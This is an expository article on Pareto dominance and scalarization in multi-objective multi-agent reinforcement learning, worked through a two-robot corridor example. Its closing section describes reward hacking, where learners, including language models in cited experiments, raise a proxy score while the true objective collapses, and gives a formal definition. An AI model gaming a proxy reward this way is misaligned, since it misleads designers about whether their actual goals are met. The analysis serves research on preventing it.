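# Pareto efficiency and incomplete orderings of joint behaviour in multi-objective multi-agent learning

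## Why joint behaviour scored on several objectives is only partly ordered

Multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning studies groups of learners that act in a shared environment and are judged on several objectives, such as throughput, safety and energy use. The usual examples are traffic systems, electricity grids and supply chains. Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024), in *MOMALAND*, a collection of test environments for the field, observe that designers often simplify such problems by hard-coding a trade-off among the objectives or by handing every decision to a single agent. Without that simplification, each joint behaviour has a separate score for each objective. When each of two behaviours is better on a different objective, neither ranks above the other until someone decides how much of one objective is worth how much of the other.

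### Agents, joint policies and value vectors

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot or a traffic light controller. At each time step, the environment is in some state and every agent picks an action. The combination of actions determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history of observations if the agent sees only part of the state. The joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) combines the policies of all n agents. Each agent controls only its own policy, but what happens to the group depends on the joint policy.

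After every step the agents receive a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is one number, and an agent learns by adjusting its policy so as to raise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ. With d objectives the reward becomes a vector of d numbers, one per objective. The return is then a vector too, and the value vector of a joint policy is the expected return, objective by objective:

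V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π ]

Here rₜ is the reward vector at step t, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policies. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) build this model in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey whose classification later work still uses. They start with the stochastic game, the standard model of several agents whose actions together change a shared state, and replace each agent's reward number with a vector.

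A small example illustrates most of what follows. Two robots, A and B, share a narrow warehouse corridor, and each drives either Fast or Slow. Their operator scores the pair on throughput and safety, each from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). A carries slightly more per trip, so it matters which robot drives fast. The name of each joint policy gives A's speed first.

| Joint policy | Throughput | Safety |
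|---|---|---|
| Fast-Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Slow-Slow | 0 | 10 |
| Fast-Slow | 4 | 4 |
| Slow-Fast | 3 | 4 |

Nothing in the corridor is random, so every run of Fast-Slow yields (4,4), which is also its value vector. The four rows are the only possible joint policies unless the robots can also toss a coin.

### What dominance ranks and what it leaves open

A value vector u Pareto-dominates another vector v if it is at least as high on every objective (uⱼ ≥ vⱼ for every j) and strictly higher on at least one (uⱼ > vⱼ for some j). A joint policy dominates another when its value vector dominates the other's. Two different vectors are incomparable when neither dominates the other.

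The corridor has four joint policies, and dominance ranks only one of the six pairs they form. Fast-Slow dominates Slow-Fast because its throughput is 4 rather than 3 and the two are equally safe. In each of the other five pairs, the policy with higher throughput is less safe, so the two are incomparable. Throughput falls and safety rises from Fast-Fast to the two mixed policies to Slow-Slow.

The undominated joint policies, here Fast-Fast, Slow-Slow and Fast-Slow, make up the Pareto set. Their value vectors, (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), make up the Pareto front. Felten and colleagues keep the two terms separate for rigour, while Rădulescu and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the joint policies themselves. Listing the whole set is usually impossible in problems of realistic size, partly because the number of joint policies grows quickly with the number of agents. Two robots with two speeds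 each have four joint policies, and ten such robots have 1,024. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the practical aim as finding a finite collection of joint policies whose value vectors are close to the front.

Slow-Fast is outside the Pareto set only because Fast-Slow dominates it. It is incomparable with Fast-Fast and with Slow-Slow. If a worn motor leaves A unable to drive Fast, the remaining joint policies are Slow-Slow and Slow-Fast. Neither dominates the other, so Slow-Fast is now in the Pareto set although its scores have not changed. Whether a joint policy is undominated depends on which alternatives the agents have.

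Dominance is transitive. If u is at least as high as v on every objective, and v is at least as high as w, then u is at least as high as w on every objective, and strictly higher wherever either step was strict. Dominance therefore cannot form a cycle. Incomparability is not transitive, since Slow-Fast is incomparable with Fast-Fast, and Fast-Fast is incomparable with Fast-Slow, yet Fast-Slow dominates Slow-Fast. So it would be a mistake to treat the undominated joint policies as tied.

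A preorder is a transitive relation that ranks everything at least as high as itself. A preorder that never ties two different things is a partial order, and a relation that ranks every pair is complete. The relation "at least as high on every objective" is a partial order on vectors but only a preorder on joint policies, since two different joint policies can produce the same vector. Dominance never produces cycles, but it often leaves a pair unranked. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, contrast it with majority voting, which ranks every pair when the number of voters is odd and there are no ties, but can produce cycles.

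By Szpilrajn's theorem, any preorder can be extended to a complete one, called a completion, without reversing anything it already ranked. The difficulty is that there can be many completions. Dominance ranks only one pair of the four corridor policies, placing Fast-Slow above Slow-Fast. Of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, 12 preserve that order. Fast-Fast comes first in some of these 12 rankings and last in others.

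A relation that ranks more pairs than dominance needs further assumptions, because dominance already captures everything that follows from the weak assumption that more of each objective is never worse. A utility function turns a vector into a single number that expresses how someone values the trade-offs, and under this assumption the number never falls when a score rises. If one vector dominates another, every such function gives it at least as high a number. If two vectors are incomparable, some of these functions give the higher number to one and some to the other. For example, an operator who counts only throughput puts Fast-Fast above Slow-Slow, and one who counts only safety does the opposite. Ranking the pair therefore takes information about the operator, which the scores do not contain. Felten and colleagues describe two schools of thought. The axiomatic approach takes the Pareto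 set as the solution. The utility-based approach uses whatever else the designers know about the user, such as a minimum safety requirement, to arrive at a smaller set.

Dominance ranks fewer pairs of joint behaviours as objectives are added. If the entries of two score vectors are all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the chance that one vector dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵈ, where d is the number of objectives. That is one half for two objectives, one eighth for four and one in 512 for ten. Real objectives are rarely independent, and when they conflict, as speed and safety do, dominance ranks even fewer pairs. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nonetheless argues for vector rewards where trade-offs among safety, fairness and efficiency should stay explicit, because a single number would hide them.

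### Efficient across objectives and efficient across agents

"Pareto efficient" has an older use in economics, where an outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. There, the entries of the vector correspond to different people, whereas in the corridor they correspond to different objectives of one team. The two definitions have the same form, so they are easy to confuse in a field that has both several agents and several objectives.

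Efficiency across agents and efficiency across objectives can select very different joint policies. Suppose the robots belong to two firms that care only about throughput. The firms' payoffs are then (10,10) for Fast-Fast, (0,0) for Slow-Slow, (4,4) for Fast-Slow and (3,3) for Slow-Fast. Across agents, Fast-Fast dominates the other three joint policies. Across objectives, three joint policies are still undominated, because safety is still scored even if neither firm cares about it. Now suppose A's owner cares only about throughput and B's owner only about safety. The owners' payoffs then equal the value vectors, and the two senses of efficiency coincide. Rădulescu and colleagues treat this case, with one objective per agent, as a way of modelling altruism. Agents that at least agree to discard dominated joint policies will help each other whenever doing so doesn't reduce their own payoffs.

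Agents can also conflict even when they have the same priorities. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe two autonomous vehicles at a junction without signals. If both strongly favour efficiency, they may enter together and collide, and if both strongly favour safety, they may both wait.

When the agents receive different rewards, each also has its own trade-off, which the others influence. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, use the example of two adjacent traffic signals, which must each balance throughput against fairness to their own queues. Cars that leave one junction join the queues at the other, so whether a controller can increase throughput without reducing fairness depends on its neighbour's signal plan. An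 engineer therefore cannot work out the efficient policies for each junction separately and then combine them.

With individual rewards, then, the value of a joint policy is no longer one vector. It is a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each objective. Rădulescu and colleagues have a small commuting game that shows what becomes of dominance. Two commuters, X and Y, travel to the same place. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, a train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30, and two people who both choose the taxi split the fare. Costs and times count as negative scores. If X takes the taxi and Y the train, the matrix is:

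| | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| X (taxi) | −20 | −10 |
| Y (train) | −5 | −30 |

If X and Y share the taxi, both rows are (−10, −10). For X, sharing the taxi dominates riding alone because it is just as quick and half the price. For Y, the train is cheaper but slower than a shared taxi, so the two outcomes are incomparable.

Felten and colleagues extend dominance to such matrices by requiring that every agent's row be at least as high on every objective and that at least one agent's row dominate its counterpart. This is the same as treating the matrix as one vector of n × d numbers and applying the ordinary definition. With one objective it reduces to the economists' notion, and where all agents have the same row it reduces to dominance across a team's objectives. They name the relation "Pareto-Nash dominance", but it compares any two joint policies, including pairs that no agent could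 move between by changing its own behaviour alone. In the commuting game, all six pairs of joint policies are incomparable, so all four joint policies are undominated, even though each commuter's own row is dominated in the joint policy where that commuter pays for a taxi alone.

Giving agents individual rewards enlarges the table of rewards and can also make the agents disagree about which joint policies to discard. Agents with a common reward vector always agree on this. As Rădulescu and colleagues note, when the vectors differ, a joint policy can be the only undominated one for one agent and dominated for another.

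### Whose reward and whose utility

As the example of the robots' two owners showed, what agents receive is separate from how they value it. Rădulescu and colleagues base their taxonomy on this distinction. Rewards are either team rewards, where every agent receives the same vector, or individual rewards. Utility comes in three kinds. Under team utility, all agents share one utility function. Under individual utility, each agent has its own. Under social-choice utility, an additional social welfare function weighs the agents' utilities, and possibly their reward vectors, from the perspective of someone outside the group who wants, for example, a fair result.

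| Reward | Utility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Team | Agents that all work for one company, or players on one football side |
| Team | Individual | Players on a shared quest in an online game, who all earn the same experience points, currency and gear but value them differently |
| Team | Social choice | A government that balances delays against costs in planning road maintenance |
| Individual | Individual | The two commuters |
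| Individual | Social choice | An auction in which the winning bid and fair payments both count |

Team reward with team utility is by far the most common setting in the literature. In principle it reduces to a problem in which a single agent picks everyone's actions, although the number of joint actions makes that agent's task much larger. The corridor example belongs to this setting because it has one operator. If the same two robots served two owners who both received the team's scores but valued them differently, the example would move to the second row of the table, but its vectors and its Pareto set would not change. In the social-choice settings, the designer must also account for agents that may misstate their preferences to influence the outcome. The standard remedy is a system of payments under which agents gain nothing by lying.

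The table has no row for individual rewards with team utility. The survey rejects that combination as unrealistic because one utility function applied to different reward vectors still produces different utilities, so the agents' interests can still clash. But the later paper *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) lists it among the settings researchers have studied, and Wang and colleagues study a similar setting, in which each agent has its own vector of guiding rewards while a shared team return measures the group's performance. The survey's objection is sound for what agents ultimately want, but it has less force where the individual vectors serve only as training signals.

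*Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* also describes the most general case, individual utility functions, as unsolved. Each agent has to optimise its own function while its reward depends on other agents that are optimising theirs. For the special case where every agent's utility is a weighted sum of its objectives, Lin and colleagues reduce the problem to ordinary games with a single reward per agent.

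### Averaging first or judging first

A joint policy that involves chance produces different vectors on different runs, and there are two places to apply the utility function u. One can average the returns and then apply u to the average, which gives the scalarised expected returns (SER). Or one can apply u to the return of each run and then average the results, which gives the expected scalarised returns (ESR). With R for the vector return of a single run:

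SER = u( E[R] )  and  ESR = E[ u(R) ]

Suppose the two robots toss a shared coin before each run, and both drive Fast on heads and Slow on tails. The outcome is (10,0) or (0,10) with equal probability. The operator's utility is the product of the two scores, so a run with no throughput or no safety is worth nothing. Under SER, the average vector is (5,5), so the utility is 5 × 5 = 25. Under ESR, heads gives 10 × 0 = 0 and tails gives 0 × 10 = 0, so the average utility is 0.

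Fast-Slow involves no chance, so it is worth 4 × 4 = 16 under both criteria. With the same robots, scores and utility function, an operator who uses SER prefers the coin, 25 to 16, and one who uses ESR prefers Fast-Slow, 16 to 0. When utility is the product of two scores, the ESR value minus the SER value is the covariance of the scores. The covariance is −25 here because one score is high whenever the other is low. SER does not reflect this because it averages each score before multiplying.

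The right criterion depends on whether the user cares about average outcomes or the outcome of each run. In Rădulescu and colleagues' commuting example, someone who must keep within a monthly travel budget and be on time for at least 75% of trips cares about averages and needs SER, while someone who cannot be late on any single day needs ESR. The choice usually matters for safety scores, because a good average can include runs that nobody would accept.

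If the utility function is a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, prove this for games with vector payoffs and show how much the criteria can differ for other utility functions. In one of their games, a player whose utility is the sum of the squared scores mixes evenly between two actions, and the outcome is (3,1) or (1,3). Under ESR the player's utility is 10, the same as for either action alone, so the player has no reason to stop mixing. Under SER the utility is computed from the average vector (2,2) and is only 8, so the player would do better to choose one action. Which behaviour is stable can therefore depend on whether the averaging is done before or after the utility function is applied.

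The coin also shows a limit of dominance. Its average vector (5,5) dominates (4,4), so if the coin were an available joint policy, Fast-Slow would leave the Pareto set. That would lose nothing under SER, but under ESR the product-minded operator would lose the better option, because dominance between value vectors compares averages and this operator does not judge by averages. Discarding dominated joint policies is safe under SER or when utility is a weighted sum, but not under ESR in general. In 2019 Rădulescu and colleagues knew of no work that had constructed the right set of candidates for the general ESR case. In the corridor example, the available joint policies are the four without a coin, except where the coin is reintroduced.

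### Incomparable, equally good, or not yet known

Dominance does not rank Fast-Fast (10,0) against Fast-Slow (4,4), but this does not make them equally good. Suppose better tyres raise Fast-Slow to (4.5,4). If the two had been equally good before, Fast-Slow would now be better, yet dominance still does not rank them. Comparing both with Slow-Fast leads to the same conclusion without changing any scores. Fast-Slow dominates Slow-Fast and Fast-Fast does not, whereas two equally good options would compare in the same way with any third option.

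Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* (Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, revised 2025) illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one, so the original two were not equal. Philosophers dispute what this shows about values. Some hold that one career is better or that the two are equal, and that we don't know which. John Broome and others attribute such cases to vagueness in the phrase "better than". Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. This dispute does not arise for value vectors, because comparing their components shows that neither (4.5,4) nor (10,0) dominates the other. The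 dispute does arise when we ask what the operator's own values imply about the pair.

When dominance does not rank two joint behaviours, the operator may still have a definite ranking that the designer does not know. Rădulescu and colleagues describe cases where the objectives correspond to goods whose market prices may shift before training ends; once the prices are known, the trade-off is settled. They also describe a patient choosing a treatment for a serious illness, who cannot put into a formula how much chance of a cure is worth how many side effects. Such a patient may still know what to choose when shown the real alternatives. It is also possible that the operator has no ranking of the two behaviours. Dominance leaves the same pairs unranked in all these cases, but the sensible next step differs. Asking the operator more questions helps if a ranking exists. If none exists, the operator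 can still answer, but the answers may be inconsistent.

A forced choice between two options always yields a pick, so one pick is little evidence of whether someone is indifferent between them or cannot decide. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue against the common belief in economics that preferences revealed by choices must be complete, and show that a pattern of choices may distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them in real people is harder, and *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), which studies the question in the laboratory, calls it a challenging task.

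Nishimura and Ok model this difference by giving each decision-maker two relations. The first contains only the rankings the person is sure of, and it is transitive but may be incomplete. The second records what the person picks from each pair, and it is complete but may contain cycles. The picks must be consistent with the sure rankings. For example, if an operator who has to choose picks Slow-Fast over Fast-Fast, and is sure that Fast-Slow is better than Slow-Fast, then the operator should also pick Fast-Slow over Fast-Fast. In this model, picks between incomparable options are therefore not arbitrary, even when the person would not defend them as rankings.

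## What a weighted sum can and cannot select

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so a designer with several objectives needs a way to get from a value vector to a number. Any function that does this is a scalarization. The usual choice is linear scalarization, a weighted sum of the objectives:

S(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … + w_dV_d(π)

The weights w₁, …, w_d are non-negative and sum to one. In the corridor, w is the weight on throughput and 1 − w is the weight on safety.

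A weighted sum is popular mainly because it is convenient. If the designer applies the weights to the reward vector at every step, the expected return of the resulting single reward equals the weighted sum of the expected returns. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that each choice of weights therefore defines an ordinary problem with one reward, and that existing algorithms apply to it unchanged.

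### Positive weights never select a dominated joint policy

If every weight is positive, a joint policy π with the highest weighted sum S(π) is in the Pareto set. Suppose some other joint policy π′ dominated π. Then Vⱼ(π′) ≥ Vⱼ(π) for every objective j, with a strict inequality for at least one. Multiplying each inequality by its positive weight and adding them gives S(π′) > S(π), which contradicts π having the highest sum.

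The proof works only if every weight is positive. Suppose a new rule forbids the robots to drive at the same speed, which leaves Fast-Slow (4,4) and Slow-Fast (3,4). With all the weight on safety, the two tie at 4, so an algorithm may return Slow-Fast even though Fast-Slow dominates it. When some weights are zero, a maximiser is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is strictly better on every objective.

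### Fast-Slow scores 4 under every weighting

The converse is false. In the corridor, at least one joint policy in the Pareto set does not have the highest weighted sum for any weights.

| Joint policy | Value vector | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Fast | (10,0) | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Slow-Slow | (0,10) | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Fast-Slow | (4,4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow-Fast | (3,4) | 3.75 | 3.5 | 3.25 |

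Fast-Slow scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4 whatever w is. Fast-Fast scores 10w and Slow-Slow scores 10(1 − w). The larger of these two scores is always at least 5 because they add up to 10, so no weights select Fast-Slow, although nothing dominates it.

The selected behaviour also switches abruptly at w = 0.5, from Slow-Slow below it to Fast-Fast above it. A designer who raises w from 0.49 to 0.51, hoping for slightly more throughput, moves the robots from (0,10) to (10,0), and no weight in between produces a compromise.

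Each choice of positive weights produces a completion of the dominance order, unless it creates ties. Of the 12 tie-free completions for the corridor, six put Fast-Slow first, three put Fast-Fast first and three put Slow-Slow first. As w goes from 0 to 1, the weighted sum produces all six that put Fast-Fast or Slow-Slow first, but none that put Fast-Slow first.

All vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means sliding that line outward until it touches the last attainable point. Fast-Slow lies below the segment from (0,10) to (10,0), so the line always reaches it before at least one of the endpoints. If Fast-Slow scored (6,6), it would lie above the segment, and every w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums can also miss Pareto-optimal policies of a single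 agent if that agent must act deterministically.

Whether the omission matters depends on the operator's utility. An operator whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives loses nothing, because it never ranks Fast-Slow first. But the operator who multiplies the two scores values Fast-Slow at 16 and both extremes at 0, so every choice of weights selects a joint policy that it values at 0.

### What "equal weights" means depends on the units

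If the operator records throughput as a percentage of capacity, Fast-Fast becomes (100,0) and Fast-Slow becomes (40,4). Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow used to tie under equal weights, but now they score 50 and 5. The throughput weight w at which the selection switches between them falls from 1/2 to 1/11, so even a weight of 0.1 selects Fast-Fast. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum despite a small weight, and that designers may have to adjust the weights several times to get the balance they want.

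Even when every objective is on a scale from 0 to 10, weighting them equally is a value judgement, because it treats going from the worst to the best throughput as worth as much as going from the worst to the best safety.

Changing the units of a score changes which weights select a given joint policy, but not which joint policies can be selected. If throughput numbers grow tenfold, a designer can divide the throughput weight by ten, rescale the weights to sum to one, and recover the old ranking. So no choice of units lets a weighted sum select Fast-Slow. Taking the square root of both scores does make Fast-Slow selectable, since equal weights then give it 2 and each extreme about 1.58. But the square root makes the first points of safety count for more than later ones, so it changes the utility function and not just the units.

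### Supported points and the convex coverage set

A supported point is a point of the Pareto front that has the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. In the corridor, (10,0) and (0,10) are supported, but (4,4) is not. A convex coverage set is a collection of joint policies that contains a maximiser of the weighted sum for each choice of weights. Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow together form such a set, with one fewer joint policy than the Pareto set. An operator with a linear utility needs only these two, whatever the weights.

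Each joint policy's weighted score is a straight line when plotted against w. Fast-Fast rises from 0 to 10, Slow-Slow falls from 10 to 0, and Fast-Slow is flat at 4. The highest line at each weight gives the best attainable score, which forms a V with its lowest point at 5, where w = 0.5. The highest of several straight lines is always a convex curve made of straight pieces. Each piece belongs to one member of the coverage set, and the selected behaviour switches at each corner. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best weighted value has this shape for sequential problems with many states. Some algorithms that search for the front use the shape to decide which weights to try next.

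### Shared and separate coins

The shared coin from the earlier example averages (5, 5), which dominates Fast-Slow. More generally, a shared signal that comes up Fast with probability p gives (10p, 10(1 − p)), so the robots can reach any point on the segment between (10, 0) and (0, 10) by varying p.

Robots without a shared signal can still each toss their own coin. If both coins are fair, each of the four joint policies comes up a quarter of the time, and the average is (4.25, 4.5). This is worse than sharing one coin because the robots end up at different speeds half the time.

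In general, let A drive Fast with probability a and B with probability b, independently. The averages are:

throughput = 4a + 3b + 3ab  
safety = 10 − 6a − 6b + 2ab

One useful mixture, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, has an average of (4.32, 4.48). This dominates Fast-Slow, and no other pair of independent probabilities dominates it. Yet no weights select it, because its weighted score is never above 4.48, while for any weights at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more.

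This happens because the expected weighted score is linear in each robot's own probability when the other's is fixed. Robot A can therefore move to a = 0 or a = 1 without lowering the score, and robot B can then do the same with b. So the score always has a maximum where neither robot randomises.

*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) establishes a much more general version for teams whose members have different information. When the team minimises one expected cost, deterministic policies are optimal, and private randomness does not help a team whose members' actions affect what the others observe. A team with several objectives can benefit from randomness, as the corridor example shows, but a weighted sum turns those objectives into one expected score.

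### Convexity for one agent and for a team

Lu and colleagues show that the attainable value vectors of a single agent's policies form a convex set in a standard setting, where the agent has finitely many states and actions, its returns are discounted, and its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Convexity means that if two vectors are attainable, so is every vector on the segment between them. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore has the highest weighted sum for some weights. For over a decade, researchers had assumed that the set was not convex, even if the agent could randomise, and concluded that weighted sums must miss part of the front.

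One of their two proofs uses the occupancy measure ν(s,a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The value vector is a weighted total of these shares:

V = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ν(s,a) r(s,a)

Some policy can produce the shares ν(s,a) exactly when they are non-negative and solve a system of linear equations. Under these equations, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, after allowing for the starting state and the discount. Any average of two solutions is also a solution, and dividing its ν(s,a) by the total share of state s gives a policy whose value vector lies between those of the two original policies.

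The result is less useful in practice than it seems. The attainable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and deterministic policies produce its corners. Lu and colleagues note that almost every choice of weights selects a corner. Suppose a single controller drives both robots and can randomise. The front is then the whole segment from (0,10) to (10,0). At w = 0.5 all its points tie, and at any other weight one of the endpoints has the highest weighted sum. The point (5,5) is now supported, but a designer cannot guarantee it by choosing weights, since w = 0.5 may return any point on the segment. Qiu and colleagues also object that weighted sums give too little control over which tied policy an algorithm returns. With three or more objectives, as Li and colleagues explain, it takes considerable work to determine which faces belong to the front, even when all the corners are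 known.

Lu and colleagues address this by adding a bonus for randomness to every reward, equal to the entropy of the action probabilities times a constant α. The bonus bends the flat faces outward, so each choice of positive weights has one best point, and that point moves smoothly as the weights change. For the single controller with α = 1, equal weights give an average of about (4.69, 4.77), and w = 0.55 gives about (6.56, 2.96), where the plain weighted sum would jump to (10,0). The equal-weight average falls short of (5,5) because the bonus makes the controller sometimes pick the mixed speeds. In four simulated locomotion tasks, the resulting algorithm scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods across randomly drawn weights. Raising α to 0.8 on one of the tasks lowered the final performance.

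The convexity result does not hold for a team whose members randomise independently. In the corridor, throughput plus safety equals 10 − 2a − 3b + 5ab. This sum is 10 only when both robots always drive Fast or both always drive Slow, so the team can attain (10,0) and (0,10) but not (5,5), the point halfway between them.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that the argument fails when agents act independently. The probability of a joint action must then be the product of the agents' separate probabilities, which adds quadratic equations to the system for the occupancy measure, so the average of two solutions need not be a solution. If all the agents observe the state and share a fresh random signal at every step, they can imitate a single controller, and Lu and colleagues' result applies.

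### When the average is the wrong measure

The shared coin suits an operator who judges by averages (SER), but not one who needs every run to be acceptable (ESR). Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, observe that in safety-critical settings randomised policies can dominate deterministic ones on average but may have catastrophic outcomes. They add that people often prefer deterministic policies because they are easier to interpret and for accountability. Where deterministic policies are preferred, Fast-Slow stays in the Pareto set, but a weighted sum does not select it.

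When runs are frequent and only the total counts, the robots may not need chance, because a shared calendar can replace the coin. If they both drive Fast on even days and Slow on odd days, they average (5,5) over any two consecutive days. Robots with memory can alternate in the same way within a single run if they meet many times and keep count. This helps explain why deterministic policies with memory can dominate deterministic policies without it, a fact that Röpke and colleagues rely on.

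### Distance to an ideal point

Chebyshev scalarization measures how far a joint policy falls short of an ideal point z, whose entries are the best attainable scores on each objective taken separately. It then looks only at the worst weighted shortfall:

C(π) = maxⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − Vⱼ(π))

The rule selects the joint policy with the smallest C. In the corridor, the ideal is (10,10), which no joint policy attains. With equal weights, Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow each have a worst weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Fast-Slow has 0.5 × 6 = 3 and Slow-Fast has 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so the rule selects Fast-Slow.

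The weights also give finer control when the robots can randomise. With a shared signal, a throughput weight of w selects the mixture that drives Fast with probability w, so the average moves from (0,10) to (10,0) as w rises. With separate coins and equal weights, the rule selects a mixture that no weighted sum could select, with roughly a = 0.61 and b = 0.41 and an average of about (4.4, 4.4).

The rule can tie a dominated joint policy with the one that dominates it. At w = 0.4, the largest weighted shortfall for both Fast-Slow and Slow-Fast is in safety, at 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so Fast-Slow's extra unit of throughput makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues prove that minimisers under positive weights are in general only weakly Pareto optimal, though a minimiser with no ties is Pareto optimal. The augmented Chebyshev function, a common fix, adds a small multiple of the total shortfall. This breaks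 the tie in favour of Fast-Slow, whose total is 12 compared with 13 for Slow-Fast.

The rule is also harder to optimise. The designer has to solve one learning problem per objective to find the ideal point. The worst shortfall of a whole run is not a sum of per-step amounts, so it cannot serve as an ordinary reward, and its slope changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst. Qiu and colleagues get around this by keeping a second set of weights that shifts towards whichever objective has the largest shortfall, while training the policy on the current weighted sum. The number of samples their method needs to come within ε of the minimum grows roughly as 1/ε².

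Their method works only for policies that may randomise, and they leave the deterministic case open. The method could well fail for robots without a shared signal, because each policy update again uses a weighted sum, which in the corridor favours one extreme or the other.

*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines Chebyshev weights with an actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. The method is guaranteed to converge only to approximately Pareto-stationary policies. No small adjustment to such a policy improves every objective at once, though a large change still might. The number of samples the method needs depends on the smallest weight.

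### Constraints, priorities and thresholds

An operator can instead maximise one objective and set minimum levels for the others. Requiring a safety of at least 3 rules out Fast-Fast, and Fast-Slow has the highest throughput of the remaining joint policies. This method can select any point on a Pareto front if the minimum levels equal that point's scores on the other objectives. Any other joint policy that meets those levels and does at least as well on the first objective must have the same value vector, since otherwise it would dominate the point.

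Making a team learn under such constraints is much harder. The standard method attaches a multiplier λ to the safety requirement and maximises throughput + λ(safety − 3), raising λ while the robots violate the requirement and lowering it otherwise. For any fixed λ, this objective is a weighted sum, up to a constant and a change of scale. Maximising it selects Fast-Fast for λ below 1 and Slow-Slow for λ above 1, but never Fast-Slow.

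Chen and colleagues give an example in which a team loses return because its agents randomise independently. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step and earn a reward of 1 when their choices match. One safety score is 1 when both choose 0, and another is 1 when both choose 1. The discounted total of each safety score must be at least 1/8. The discount factor is 1/2, so no return can exceed 2. Agents that coordinate their randomness reach 2, because they can always match while sometimes both choosing 0 and sometimes both choosing 1. Independent agents reach at most 5/4, for example when each chooses 0 with probability 1/4.

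On this example, the multiplier method alternated between both agents choosing 0 and both choosing 1, each of which violates one of the constraints. A single agent that may randomise does not face this difficulty, since its attainable set is convex. An alternative method that adjusts the policies without multipliers came close to the best independent solution from several starting points. In a second example, the alternative stayed far below the required safety level while the multiplier method found the optimum, so neither method is reliably better.

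A constraint on average safety can also allow unsafe runs. With a shared signal, the robots can achieve an average safety of at least 3 by driving Fast together on 70% of runs, for an average of (7,3). If the operator wants every run to be reasonably safe, the requirement has to apply to each run.

Lexicographic priority ranks the objectives by importance and uses a lower one only to break ties. With safety first, the corridor ranking is Slow-Slow, Fast-Slow, Slow-Fast, Fast-Fast. The operator needs no weights, but no gain in throughput can make up for even the smallest loss of safety. If there are finitely many joint policies, an extreme enough weighted sum gives the same ranking, and in the corridor any positive w below 4/11 is extreme enough. Lexicographic priority therefore fails to select Fast-Slow, whichever objective comes first.

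Adding a threshold changes the result. If safety above 3 earns no further credit, Slow-Slow, Fast-Slow and Slow-Fast all tie on the first objective, and Fast-Slow wins on throughput. Any threshold above 0 and up to 4 selects Fast-Slow, but if the operator sets it at 4.1, Slow-Slow is selected and throughput falls from 4 to 0.

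## How fixed weights conceal trade-offs that learners exploit

A learning algorithm starts from some behaviour, tries variations and shifts towards whichever scored higher, rather than comparing every joint policy and picking the one with the highest weighted sum. Weights fixed before training therefore determine which behaviours are rewarded during training, as well as which one counts as best. A learner can raise the sum for a long time by improving whichever objective is easiest to improve. In several language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026, the sum rose while the most important objective collapsed.

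### Reward hacking as a reversed ranking

Researchers call such failures reward hacking: optimising an imperfect measure, the proxy reward, leads to poor results on the true reward, which expresses what the designer actually wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

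J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then improves the proxy and worsens the true result. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, so a particular learner may never make the move.

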